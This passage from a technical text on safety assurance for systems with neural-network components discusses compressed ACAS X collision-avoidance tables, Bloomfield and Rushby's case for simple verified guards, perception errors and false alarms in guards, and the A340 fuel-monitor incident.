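The networks thus get roughly 7,500 entries wrong in HCAS and 800,000 in VCAS, and the list corrects them all. Both systems would fit on a current flight management computer with 512 MB of memory, while an ACAS X implementation with full tables needs at least 4 GiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact list would shrink VCAS to about 20 MiB.

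Training took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 for VCAS. Because the networks only have to memorise a finite table, with no unseen cases, the developers deliberately trained and tested them on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake. The error over the whole table is zero, which also answers EASA's demand for a numerical bound on how well performance carries over to new inputs.

Real aircraft don't always fly on grid points, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point. The original tables blend the values of neighbouring entries, and the two methods can give different advice between grid points. HCAS also covers only one speed, 200 feet per second, for both aircraft.

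Matching the table doesn't rule out collisions, but rounding the inputs makes them easier to search for, because every input in a cell gets the same advice. Bak and Tran's backward search from collision states should therefore work on the finished system as is.

### Assuring the guard instead of the network

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the safety case for a system with learned components should rest mostly on guards, a view they call the *dependability perspective*. Testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, so assurance has to come from understanding why a system works. Engineers have that understanding of conventional software, but not of trained networks. They should therefore treat a network as an untrusted component and put their effort into a simple guard they can understand completely. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby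 summarise this as aiming for the safe use of AI instead of "safe AI".

Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance systems, which use no machine learning, can detect when the aircraft is about to leave and turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track instead of a shared road.

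The claim that nobody can assure learned components is too strong for small controllers. A reachability proof can cover every command a network might give without explaining its weights. But a proof about the guard is usually far easier, and it doesn't have to be redone when the network changes. The two proofs can also work together, since the one about the network can show that the guard will rarely need to act.

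### What the guard can perceive

A guard can approve an unsafe command if its sensor data is wrong. In the small loop, suppose the position sensor reads 0.6 when the vehicle is at 0.9. A command of −0.2 passes the check, because the guard calculates the next position as 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The vehicle is actually heading for 0.8, and a push of more than 0.2 will take it out of its lane. If the network uses the same sensor, the error affects both the network and the guard, and belongs in Littlewood and Rushby's C.

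Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as the main difficulty for self-driving cars. Checking whether a planned manoeuvre is safe is straightforward if the guard has everyone's position, but getting those positions usually takes machine learning. They describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never determined where she was going. A guard that relied on the same software would have had no better information.

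Simple automatic braking is easier to assure, but it covers fewer dangers. A US study sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current braking systems help somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

A guard could use its own learned perception, with different sensors and training data. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to help, but nobody can show by how much. Some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, so the guard and the controller may fail together.

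### When switching causes the failure

An incident on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows how switching logic can make a working monitor ineffective. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and both had known faults. The computer in use was rated healthier, but it couldn't send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system blocked its alarm unless both control computers had failed completely, probably to prevent false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

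Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check the conditions that matter for the safety of the whole aircraft, such as enough fuel in each tank. Checking whether each computer meets its own specification is less useful, because the mistake is often in the specification.

False alarms can also be dangerous. Suppose a guard brakes a car unnecessarily once in 10,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these stops causes a fatal collision from behind. The unnecessary stops alone would then cause 10⁻⁷ fatal collisions per hour. A guard based on over-approximation will intervene unnecessarily by design. The small loop's guard overrides every command that leaves less than 0.5 of room, although nearly all pushes are much smaller than that. The main controller may have to avoid good manoeuvres because they would trigger the guard.

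It is hard to measure how often a guard is wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that if a guard brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation, so the result again depends on whether the model is right. The records also have to distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log gives only the total number of errors, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic result.
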